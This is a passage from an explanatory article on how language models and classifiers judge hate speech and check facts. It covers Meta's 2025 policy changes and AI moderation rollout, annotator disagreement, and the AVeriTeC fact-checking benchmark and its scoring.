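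Knowing who wrote a post would help in judging reclaimed slurs, but Chance and colleagues oppose building systems that guess an author's identity, because this would support surveillance. A platform that accepts their argument will have to judge many of these slurs without knowing who wrote them, even though its own users consider that important.

### Error or information

People who regard disagreement as error can point to some very doubtful labels in HateXplain. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier whose output differed from the gold label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience of hate speech detection reviewed those posts and found problems with 335. Some posts labelled "normal" contained insults aimed at a group, and some labelled "hateful" had no clear target. If the classifier's labels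 were correct for all 335, its real accuracy was about 86% instead of 69%.

That is an upper limit, because a questionable label doesn't prove the classifier right. The reviewers also examined only posts where the classifier and the gold label disagreed, so they could find bad labels that had lowered the classifier's score but not bad labels that it had matched. Even so, labelling an insult aimed at a group "normal" is hard to defend as an alternative point of view, and clearer rules and better training would presumably prevent many such labels.

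The opposing view is that disagreement contains information about the post. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) tested whether a model could predict from the text alone how much annotators would disagree. Across three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language, predicted and actual disagreement had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.45. If disagreement came only from mistakes spread at random over the posts, the text couldn't predict it. The correlation doesn't rule out error, though, because confusing posts probably cause both more mistakes and more honest disagreement.

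They also devised an "opposition index" to distinguish posts that split people into two camps from posts that people are merely unsure about:

2 × min(*P*low, *P*high) × (1 − *P*mid)

*P*low, *P*mid and *P*high are the shares of annotators who gave low, middling and high ratings. One comment in their data tells men to respect their girlfriends and quotes the degrading names they shouldn't call them. Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, so the index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. If all five had answered "maybe", the index would be 0. The models were poor at finding the most divisive posts, typically predicting an index of about 0.4 for them. Such posts are rare in the training data, and annotators may disagree partly because of their beliefs, which a model can't infer from the text.

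That comment also shows that neither side is right about every dispute. An annotator may have overlooked the word "respect", which is an error that a second reading would fix. Another may have noticed it and still object to seeing the words in print, and rereading won't change that opinion. Asking annotators to explain their answers, or to relabel some posts a month later, would help separate errors from opinions but would cost more than a majority vote.

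Clearer rules would make annotators agree more often in both cases. A rule that "quoting a degrading name in order to criticise it is not offensive" determines every annotator's label, and a language model given the rule could apply it to millions of posts. But an annotator who follows the rule may still object to the words, and the rule doesn't show that the objection is wrong. The people who write the rules now have to decide the question that the annotators disagreed about. Clear instructions also help people agree when they label factual claims, but in that case better evidence can show that one of them was mistaken.

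A platform still has to decide whether to remove the post, so it needs one rule. Researchers who build datasets don't have to choose a rule for everyone who uses their data. They can publish each annotator's answers with the gold label, as Mathew and colleagues did, and let a platform use the majority's view while someone else studies the minority's. Belay and colleagues found that datasets with individual answers are still scarce, especially in languages other than English.

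## Meta: from trained classifiers to language models that read a policy

On 7 January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. The two changes affected separate systems, though people tended to discuss them as one.

Under Meta's fact-checking programme, independent organisations rated claims, and Meta labelled the posts they rated false and showed them to fewer people. Meta replaced this programme with Community Notes like those on X. The change affected who judges a claim and what happens to the post, but not whether the claim is true.

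Meta's new conduct rules changed which posts count as violations. Its *Hateful Conduct* page shows the old and new wording together. Meta deleted its bans on declaring one protected group better than another and on saying that one dislikes a group. It also added an exception that lets users call gay people mentally ill (Fortune, 2025). Sharma (2025) lists further deletions, including the bans on describing women as household objects and on calling transgender people "it". The list also includes the ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment, but Meta only moved that ban to another part of the rules. A classifier trained on Assenmacher and colleagues' dataset should still label a post that describes women as household objects as dehumanising, but a Meta moderator should now leave it up.

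A few of the rules do depend on facts. Meta still bans Holocaust denial, which is a false claim as well as an attack. It also bans "unsupported" comparisons of different groups' inherent intelligence, so evidence could apparently make such a comparison permissible. Until 2025, Meta also banned blaming the coronavirus on people because of a protected characteristic. That rule would probably have covered the "your virus" remark in McGowan's example if the man had posted it on Facebook.

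### What the published figures measure

Meta also limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta then removed significantly fewer Facebook posts for hateful content.

In August 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had also fallen, by more than 75% since the changes began. Social Media Today called this kind of summary misleading, because a platform that removes less will also remove less by mistake. If Meta had halved its removals and taken no more care over the rest, it would have halved its wrongful removals as well.

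A better measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta first published it in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

These figures combine all of Meta's policies, from nudity to terrorism. If hateful conduct accounted for 5% of removals and moderators got only 60% of those right, Meta would still report 91% overall if it got 92.6% of the other removals right. For hateful conduct alone, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers how common violations are, how many posts Meta acted on, how many it found before anyone reported them, and how many users appealed or got their posts back, but it gives no separate precision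 figure.

Precision also doesn't measure how many hateful posts Meta misses. Those posts are reflected in prevalence, Meta's estimate of how often rule-breaking content appears. Meta reports that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas in the first half of 2026, and hateful conduct is not among the exceptions it lists. By contrast, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Both could be right if Meta now allows many of those comments.

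Measured prevalence can also change when reviewers label posts differently. Meta reported more bullying and harassment on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, but attributed the increase largely to new training that changed how reviewers labelled the samples. According to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta has since begun using AI for this measurement. If similar models both remove hateful posts and estimate how many are left, the estimate will hide their mistakes, as happened when developers used Perspective as both filter and test.

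### One post under two policies

Consider the invented post "Women should not be allowed to join the police."

| | Before 7 January 2025 | Since 7 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | No calls to limit a protected group's participation in the labour market | The same, except that users may argue for gender-based limits on military, police and teaching jobs |
| Right answer | Remove | Leave up |

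The post is the same on both dates, and its effect on a policewoman who reads it is presumably the same too. A fact-checking system would have nothing to check on either date, because the post makes a proposal rather than a factual claim.

A trained classifier learns its definition from labelled examples. Such systems typically learn to predict what a human moderator would do (European Center for Not-for-Profit Law [ECNL], 2025). One trained on decisions from 2024 would keep flagging the post after the rule changed. To correct it, Meta would have to find the affected examples, have people relabel them, and retrain the classifier. The only way to check beforehand which definition it had learned would be to test it on posts.

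A language model can instead receive the rule along with the post, so the change takes one added sentence. In the notation used earlier, *y = f(x)* becomes

*y = f(x, p)*

where *x* is the post and *p* is the policy prompt. The fact-checker's *F(C, E)* also has a second input, but new evidence can expose an earlier mistake. Meta's new rule did not show that the moderators who removed such posts in 2024 had been mistaken, because they had applied the rule they were given.

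A written policy still leaves some posts hard to judge. "Women should not be allowed to become surgeons" violates the policy because the exception covers only three kinds of job, but a model might wrongly apply the exception to surgeons too. "Gay men should not be allowed to teach" is harder because Meta permits it when the argument rests on religious beliefs. The post doesn't mention any, so the model has to guess the writer's reasons or use the rest of the conversation.

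### Open models that take a policy

In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, one of the first downloadable models built for this kind of work. It is mainly meant to screen what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots reply. It is a version of the language model Llama 2 with further training on about 14,000 labelled examples. The prompt contains a list of unsafe categories, such as violence and hate, followed by the conversation. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the categories. The probability it gives to the word "unsafe" also serves as a score, so developers can choose a threshold, as with Perspective. They can also replace the list of categories with their own, but the model was trained with Meta's list and may not apply a very different one as well.

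OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, is designed to work from whatever policy a developer writes. It reasons about the post step by step before answering, and the developer can read this reasoning, which makes some mistakes easier to find. If the model removed the post about the police, a moderator could look for signs that it had missed the exception, though a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate on complicated risks, and that reasoning about every post is slow and expensive. To save time and money, a platform can use a small classifier to pick out suspicious posts for the larger model.

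Learning from examples and reading a rule are less distinct in Meta's own system. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. The models may therefore have learned reviewers' habits, including some that nobody would put in a policy.

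### Seven systems that disagree

Platforms that buy moderation from different companies may get different definitions of hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems: the moderation tools of OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective, which closes at the end of this month. They combined the names of 125 groups with different statements to generate more than 1.3 million sentences, so they could change the group and keep the rest of the sentence the same.

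The systems often gave the same sentence very different scores. They agreed most on groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation, and less on groups defined by education, social class or personal interests. This may be because the developers all considered the characteristics that discrimination laws usually protect but made different choices about other groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool tended to flag slurs even in sentences that were not hostile, while other systems gave more weight to context.

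Generated sentences are a poor guide to how often the systems would disagree about real posts, and all seven systems are now old. But more capable models would not necessarily agree either, because two moderation systems that disagree about an insult to people who left school at 16 may both be applying their developers' definitions correctly.

### People and models label TikTok comments

The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used a language model to pick out 25,974 about immigration. They wanted to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy.

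In a pilot, annotators gave each comment a single overall judgement, and agreement was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175. The researchers then split the judgement into two questions. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy? If so, does it portray these groups negatively, for instance through stereotypes or by blaming them for social problems? A comment counts as hostile only if both answers are yes. Six crowd workers answering these questions reached an alpha of 0.43 to 0.49. They agreed more about what a comment referred to than about whether it was negative.

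The same change from one overall question to two reduced the share of comments that GPT-5.2 called hostile from 30.2% to 21.8%. The drop was largest for comments that mentioned immigration and sounded angry but did not attack immigrants. For comments on welfare and economic competition, the share the model flagged had been 29 percentage points higher than the share the annotators flagged, and using two questions cut that gap to less than one point.

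Hakimi and colleagues point out that the model's rate of 21.8% is close to the 21.7% the crowd workers found in the test set. However, they had deliberately included extra comments that GPT-5.2 had already labeled hostile in the annotators' sample. A rough correction puts the crowd's rate for the whole collection at about 17%, so the model probably labeled somewhat more comments hostile than the crowd workers would have.

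The main experiment tested whether a model's labels could replace human labels for training. The researchers fine-tuned four small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the crowd workers' majority votes. The table gives the F1 averaged over the two classes, hostile and other comments.

| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
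| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |

With equal numbers of labels, the two sources did about equally well on three classifiers, and GPT-5.2's labels did better on the fourth. With the larger set, GPT-5.2's labels did better on three of the four and cost less than a tenth as much. This is strong evidence for using models as annotators, particularly because the test favours the human labels, since the same people also supplied the test's correct answers. An expert who relabelled 120 of the test comments without seeing the crowd's labels agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them.

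The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% for the classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to its moderators would therefore catch fewer of these errors. GPT-5.2 also flagged too many comments about border control, and the two questions did not fix this. Its flag rate on these comments was 49 percentage points higher than the annotators', and an open model, Qwen3.5, was further off. These comments were a small part of the collection and hardly affected the overall scores, but a user who argues for stricter border checks might well see the mistake as political.

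### Meta's plan and its first months

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move content enforcement to "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that the tools are built on large language models. Meta plans to use each system only once it consistently outperforms current methods, and to rely less on the outside companies that supply human moderators.

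In the announcement, Meta lists terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams as the focus of its proactive enforcement. The test results cover attempts to steal login details, impersonation of celebrities, adult sexual solicitation, an account takeover, a fake shop and scam advertisements. In one test, the new systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta does not mention hateful conduct in the plan. It comes closest when it says the systems can adapt to code words, slang and changing emoji meanings.

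Most of the tests are about whether something is genuine, which can be checked. A celebrity, for example, can confirm whether an account is theirs. Success at these tasks keeps people from losing money, but it is weak evidence that the same systems can judge contempt, for which no such check exists.

According to the Financial Times report that heise online summarises, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta by June 2026, and the company aimed to have them handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for the work but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta denies that the purpose is to save money.

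It cites tests in which the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. That improvement would be modest but worthwhile at Meta's scale. The averages have the same weakness as the precision figures, since the models could be much better than people at spotting scams and worse at judging insults.

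Some of Meta's employees are much less positive. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report from 25 November, describes "skeleton teams" that have lost half or two-thirds of their staff, and tools that miss nuance, especially outside English. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Part of that rise could be due to more people reporting cases to the group, and the figures don't show how many takedowns were mistaken. Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that users can appeal. Dupré (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

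Appeals may be the weakest part of that defence. In March, Meta promised that people would keep a key role when users appeal against losing an account. By July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal against a wrongful ban only through more AI.

### The argument over automation

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, cautiously welcomed the plan. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, hope for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in languages with little training data. They also expect the models to find violations on a scale that human reviewers can't match, and to spare those reviewers some of the worst material. Their worries include bias, invented facts, fast-moving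 crises, and the models' trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want regular audits and urge Meta to publish its test results.

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into moderation by language models across the industry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it invites public comments on topics including how the models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how outsiders could audit the systems. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, which should make its advice better informed but may make it harder for readers to check. In its response, CyberWell (2026) raised the need to interpret posts in context and the inconsistent treatment of accounts that repeatedly spread hate to large audiences.

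The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) raises civil liberties concerns about AI moderation in a two-part series from July 2026. It cites a joint declaration by human rights experts from the United Nations and three regional bodies, who warned that AI moderation can lead to excessive removal, discrimination and censorship. The second part cites leaked documents showing that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That figure describes older classifiers rather than today's language models, but it shows how badly a system can perform in one language while working tolerably in others. EFF wants automated systems to assist human moderators, not replace them, and people to decide every appeal.

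The case for automation is largely about volume. Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items every quarter. If the total were 200 billion, an error rate of 0.1%, the maximum Meta reports, would mean 200 million wrongful removals. If one in a hundred affected users appealed, people would have to decide two million cases a quarter, plus any appeals against correct removals. EFF accepts that automation can spare moderators from viewing horrific material for low pay, although the people who label training data see much of the same material.

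Both sides would probably agree that a person should decide the difficult cases, but that requires a system that can tell which cases are difficult. The classifiers in the TikTok study were overconfident, which is a reason to doubt that systems can do this. More consistent enforcement also wouldn't resolve objections to the policy itself. A model that applied Meta's 2025 rules perfectly would still leave up every post calling gay people mentally ill.

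### Reordering a feed

A platform can also use a hostility score without deleting anything. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested this in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the political posts in their feeds to a language model, which checked them for antidemocratic attitudes and hostility towards the other party, such as support for political violence. The extension then moved posts that expressed these attitudes down the feed for some participants and up for others.

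Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100. Those who had seen less of this content gave ratings more than two points warmer than a comparison group's, and those who had seen more gave ratings more than two points colder. The researchers found no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Two points is a small change for one person, but the researchers compared it to about three years of change in the national average in the United States. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

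The result supports the score in a way that agreement with annotators can't, because it shows that the posts the model picked out affect how readers feel about other people. It doesn't show that any particular post was labelled correctly. Mistakes do less harm here than in a system that deletes posts, since a harmless post that the model misjudges only moves down the page. But its writer wouldn't know it had been moved and would have no decision to appeal, and Meta's employees have already complained that the company's models make harmless posts invisible.

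## AVeriTeC: how an automated fact-checker reaches a verdict

An automated fact-checker has to look things up, which the hostility classifiers described so far never do. Researchers can test these systems with AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that journalists have already checked. To build it, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) turned 8,000 fact-checking articles into 4,568 claims from 50 organisations. Each claim comes with questions, answers from the web, a verdict and a short explanation. The organisers of two later competitions added 1,215 claims in 2024 and 1,000 in 2025.

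### From a politician's sentence to a verdict

One claim is that the United States has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The dataset attributes it to Congressman Morgan Griffith and dates it 2 November 2020.

An annotator first finds the main claim in the journalists' article and adds any context readers need to understand the claim on its own. For instance, "We have 21 million unemployed" needs a country and a date. The dataset leaves out predictions and personal opinions because no evidence could verify them. It includes Griffith's claim because governments measure emissions.

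Somebody also has to decide whether a claim is worth checking, since some checkable claims, such as what a congressman had for lunch, matter to few people. In AVeriTeC, journalists had already made this decision by writing about the claim. On a live platform, a program may make it. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) describes how Facebook used algorithms to find claims worth checking and sent them to independent fact-checkers. Meta has since ended this arrangement in the United States.

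The next step is to break the claim into questions. The annotators asked three about Griffith's.

| Question | Answer | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| What were total US greenhouse gas emissions in 2007? | 7,371 million metric tons | Gives a starting point |
| When did emissions drop? | They were 6,472.3 million metric tons in 2017 | Supports it |
| Did emissions rise after 2017? | Carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018 | Counts against it |

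The third question matters most, and nothing in Griffith's wording suggests it, so a program that searches only for the claim may never find the answer. In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report that searching the web for the claim found complete evidence for six of 20 sampled claims. Using questions written by a language model raised that to nine, and using the annotators' questions raised it to 16.

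Then the program retrieves evidence. To spare teams the cost of a commercial search engine, the competition organisers supply about 1,000 web pages for each claim, including the pages the annotators used and many irrelevant ones. The program ranks passages from these pages by how many words they share with the question, by how similar their vectors are, or by both. The pages should predate the claim, so that a system can't simply copy the journalists' conclusion. (This went wrong in 2024, when the pages for some claims included articles by fact-checkers about those very claims.)

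Finally, the program chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last one covers claims on which credible sources disagree and claims that are technically true but misleading because of what they omit.

The first AVeriTeC system used a fixed rule. A small model labelled each question and answer as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. If a claim had both supporting and refuting answers, the system chose "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". For Griffith's claim, this rule gives the annotators' verdict, provided the system finds the 2018 rise. But even when the system was given the annotators' evidence, only about 10% of the claims it labelled conflicting had that label from the annotators, because the model often mistook background information for a refutation. Most newer systems have a large language model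 read all the evidence and choose the verdict.

To test whether the evidence was sufficient, a new annotator gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If this verdict differed from the first annotator's, two more people repeated both steps. If their verdicts also differed, the researchers discarded the claim. About a quarter of the claims in the dataset needed this second round.

For 100 claims, the researchers also had new annotators find their own evidence and reach their own verdicts. Agreement was 0.619 on a version of kappa that assumes each of the four verdicts is equally likely by chance, which implies the same verdict on about 71 of the 100 claims. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for most claims being refuted, was 0.503, not much above the 0.46 for hate labels in HateXplain. The tasks are hard to compare, though, because the fact-checking annotators searched the web separately,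 while HateXplain's annotators all read the same post.

### A score that requires good evidence

A program that called every claim refuted would get 61% of the verdicts right on AVeriTeC's development set, the 500 claims that researchers use for testing during development. The AVeriTeC score therefore counts a verdict only if the system also found good enough evidence:

AVeriTeC score = claims with the right verdict *and* an evidence score of at least *λ* ÷ all claims

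In 2024, the evidence score measured how closely the system's questions and answers resembled the annotators' in wording. If *n* is the number of question-and-answer pairs the annotators wrote for a claim, and *f* is a similarity between 0 and 1, the evidence score is

*u* = (1 ÷ *n*) × max Σ *f*(system's pair, annotators' pair)

where "max" means that the program matches the two sets of pairs in whichever way gives the highest total. If the best matches for three pairs had similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, *u* would be 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.3, which passes the threshold of 0.25.

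This measure penalises good evidence that differs from the reference evidence. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator found that the country ranked ninth of 53 in Africa, and another found that the average person drank 7.1 litres of alcohol. Both could be sensible evidence, but they share few words. When two sets of annotators worked on the same 100 claims, their average similarity was only 0.22, so people would often have fallen short of the standard set for systems. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also reports that one system's evidence scored well because its wording was similar to the annotators', even though it contradicted their figures. In a small sample, the scores were almost uncorrelated with people's ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system had covered.

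For 2025, the organisers had a language model split the annotators' evidence into separate facts and count how many the system's evidence supported:

evidence recall = reference facts supported ÷ all reference facts

The threshold was 0.5, and the correlation with people's ratings of coverage rose to about 0.4. However, the score counts all facts equally. A system that found the emissions for 2007 and 2017 but missed the rise in 2018 would have two of the three facts about Griffith's claim, which is enough to pass the evidence test. It would then probably answer "supported", which is the wrong verdict.

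### The results from 2024 to 2026

The table shows the winners of the two competitions and their AVeriTeC scores for claims with each verdict.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | TUDA_MAI | CTU AIC |
| Winner's score | 63% | 33% |
| Organisers' baseline | 11% | 20% |
| Supported claims | 64% | 18% |
| Refuted claims | 73% | 40% |
| Not enough evidence | 12% | 10% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 19% | 6% |

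The 2025 competition used new claims and the new evidence measure. It also allowed only open models that could run on a single graphics card and take no more than a minute per claim on average. The fall from 63% to 33% therefore doesn't mean that fact-checkers got worse. In both years, systems were weak on the two rarer verdicts. One 2024 team stopped its system from giving those verdicts because the language model gave them too often. That can raise the overall score, but the system then can't get a claim like Griffith's right.

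*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports one of the best results so far on the development set. Its system, SkillCheck, gives a language model step-by-step instructions based on the public guidelines of the news agency AFP, such as how to trace a quotation to its source. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SkillCheck got 76.9% of the verdicts right, compared with 73.9% for the same model without the instructions.

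That figure has no evidence requirement, so it isn't an AVeriTeC score and shouldn't be compared with the 63% from 2024. *ClaimCheck* (2025) allows a fairer comparison, because it lists the 2024 winner's system at 72.4% on the same development set. It also lists GPT-4o, the model inside that system, at 53.2% without evidence, which is worse than always answering "refuted". SkillCheck's F1, averaged equally over the four verdicts, was only 47.7%, so it still did poorly on the rare verdicts.

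The development claims also date from 2020, and a recent language model's training data may include text about them. In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) found that models did worse on claims published after their training data ended, so they plan to add new claims every quarter. On 199 newer claims, some with images, SkillCheck's best result with open web search was 62.9%. Chen and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which might well do better.

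*AVerImaTeC* is a dataset of 1,297 claims that combine text and images, and its annotators agreed on the verdicts with a kappa of 0.742. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) reports that the best verdict score in that year's competition was 0.55, compared with 0.11 for the baseline.

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A fact-checking program can reach a wrong verdict because it never found the right passage or because it found the passage and misjudged it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* separates these causes by giving the same small open model different evidence for the same 100 AVeriTeC claims. The model got 65% of the verdicts right when it was given the annotators' questions and answers, and 36% when it had to search archived web pages. Only 39 of the claims had all of their annotator-cited pages in the archive, so poor searching does not explain the whole drop.

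Other studies also attribute many of the errors to retrieval. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on four datasets and found that replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. Poor evidence can even reduce accuracy. On ClimateCheck, a dataset of social media claims about the climate, language models were less accurate with passages from a simple search than with no evidence.

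One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows how a search goes wrong. The claim was that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the US. A system without AFP's instructions found an order encouraging vaccination and a mandate for soldiers, and labelled the evidence conflicting. SkillCheck searched for official statements and policy, found that public health is mainly a matter for state and local governments, and correctly labelled the claim "refuted".

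An automated fact-checker can still misjudge a claim when it has all the evidence. Across AVeriTeC and two datasets of claims based on Wikipedia, the small model's system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were clearly supported or refuted, and it had the full evidence for 33 of them. In 15 cases the model itself had left the claim undecided, sometimes because it did not take a simple step such as dividing one number by another to check a percentage.

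In the other 18 cases, the model had given a verdict, but the system's safety rules withdrew it. Sometimes the model's explanation contradicted its verdict. In one case, the explanation correctly stated that Labor Day does honour workers' contributions, which refuted the claim, but the verdict was "supported". Other withdrawals resulted from errors in the rules. One rule requires extra checks for claims that report what somebody said, and it misclassified "35% of revenue goes to states" as such a claim by treating "states" as a verb. On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

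More searching didn't fix these problems. Systems that could generate follow-up questions made up to nine times as many calls to the model but weren't consistently more accurate. The experiments used a small model and claims the researchers had already seen during development, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. But when ten models from eight families were given identical evidence, all of them sometimes gave no definite verdict on claims that had a clear answer.

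### Detectors that judge the style

Some "fake news" detectors don't use evidence. Neumann and colleagues cite a survey that lists four ways to recognise misinformation: the false knowledge it contains, its writing style, how it spreads, and the credibility of its source. A style-based detector works like a toxicity classifier, except that it learns from articles labelled real or fake. In the notation used earlier, it is *y = f(x)*, with no *E* for evidence.

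Such a detector can score well on a benchmark. On ClimateCheck, a model given only the wording of each claim was right 62% of the time and beat every system that used evidence, including CTU AIC's, which won the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. Usmanova and colleagues suspect that the labels can be predicted from the claims' wording. But their test doesn't isolate tone, because the model could also have used topics or particular words.

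In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used a language model to rewrite fake news in the style of trustworthy publications. The stories were still false, but the F1 of leading text-based detectors fell by as much as 38%. The detectors had evidently relied on the typical style of fake news.

The same weakness can hurt people who are correct but rude. A style-based detector might well mark "About one person in ten is left-handed, and they should stop whining about scissors" as fake because it sounds like an angry post, while passing the polite sentence with the wrong number. Its name would then be misleading, because it would be classifying hostility, and doing so poorly, instead of detecting false claims.

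Fact-checking datasets encourage this shortcut because journalists mostly check claims they suspect are false. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of published fact-checks concerned claims that were acceptable as they stood. To balance their dataset, they used language models to correct false claims while keeping them as shareable as the originals, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by labeling dull-sounding claims as true.

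### Two hostile posts

The post "Go home, you disgusting tourists" is openly hostile, but it is an order and an insult, so the fact-checker rejects it at the first step, when it looks for a checkable claim. A badly designed program might instead search for whether tourists are disgusting and return "not enough evidence", which would misleadingly suggest that more evidence could settle the matter.

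Suppose someone writes, "Tourists got 60% of this town's litter fines last year. That's what happens when you let pigs in." The first sentence contains a checkable claim. An annotator would add the town's name and the year to that claim and leave out the second sentence, so the insult is removed before anyone searches for evidence. If the council's records show that tourists received 60% of the fines, the verdict is "supported".

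That verdict is correct, but comparing people to pigs is just as dehumanising when the figure is accurate. If a platform displayed "supported" beside the whole post, the insult might seem reasonable.

The verdict could change if the statistic were misleading. For example, if tourists made up 80% of the people in town, they would receive fewer fines per person than residents, and a careful fact-checker might choose "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". But it should choose the same verdict for a post that gave the figure politely, without the word "pigs". VeriTaS describes the problem with the statistic more precisely by scoring truth and missing context separately, each from −1 to 1, but neither score measures contempt.

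### Whether fact-checking is the objective task

Like judging hostility, fact-checking involves value judgements, starting with the choice of which claims to check. Neumann and colleagues argue that these choices affect the people who make a claim, the people who read it and the people it is about. If a system seldom selects false claims aimed at a minority for checking, those claims will spread more freely than others, even if all its verdicts are correct.

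Fact-checkers also have to decide whom to believe. *Addressing Contingency in Algorithmic (Mis)information Classification* (Domínguez Hernández et al., 2023) argues that developers take a stance on which sources are authoritative when they choose data for training and testing, and that technical papers rarely discuss this. The AVeriTeC paper does discuss it. Annotators were warned about a list of untrustworthy websites but not banned from using them, partly because a claim's origin on such a site can be evidence against the claim. Eighty-five answers in the dataset rely on a site from the list. Neumann and colleagues add that a system can wrong people who supply evidence by giving their testimony too little weight.

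Choosing between verdicts also requires judgement. US emissions fell by about 12% between 2007 and 2017. Even if emissions of all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, they would still have been about 9% below the 2007 level. "Supported" is therefore a defensible verdict on Griffith's claim. Whether leaving out the later rise makes the claim misleading depends on what "succeeded" implies and how much context a politician owes the public.

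A fact-checker also has to decide how exact a claim must be. SkillCheck checked a claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas. Statistical sources put the share at 53% to 54%, and a system without AFP's instructions accepted this as close enough, as the annotators did. SkillCheck required a source for the exact 2020 figure and returned a verdict of not enough evidence. Both systems had the population roughly right but applied different standards of proof.

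These judgements don't make the verdicts arbitrary, because once people have agreed on the claim, the acceptable sources and the standard of proof, a better measurement of Nigeria's population could show that a verdict was wrong. However, AVeriTeC's labels make fact-checking look more certain than it is, because the researchers removed claims on which annotators still disagreed after the second round. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos say that the labels relate only to the evidence the annotators found. They did not intend the dataset for building automated moderation systems.

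### Agreement across a divide

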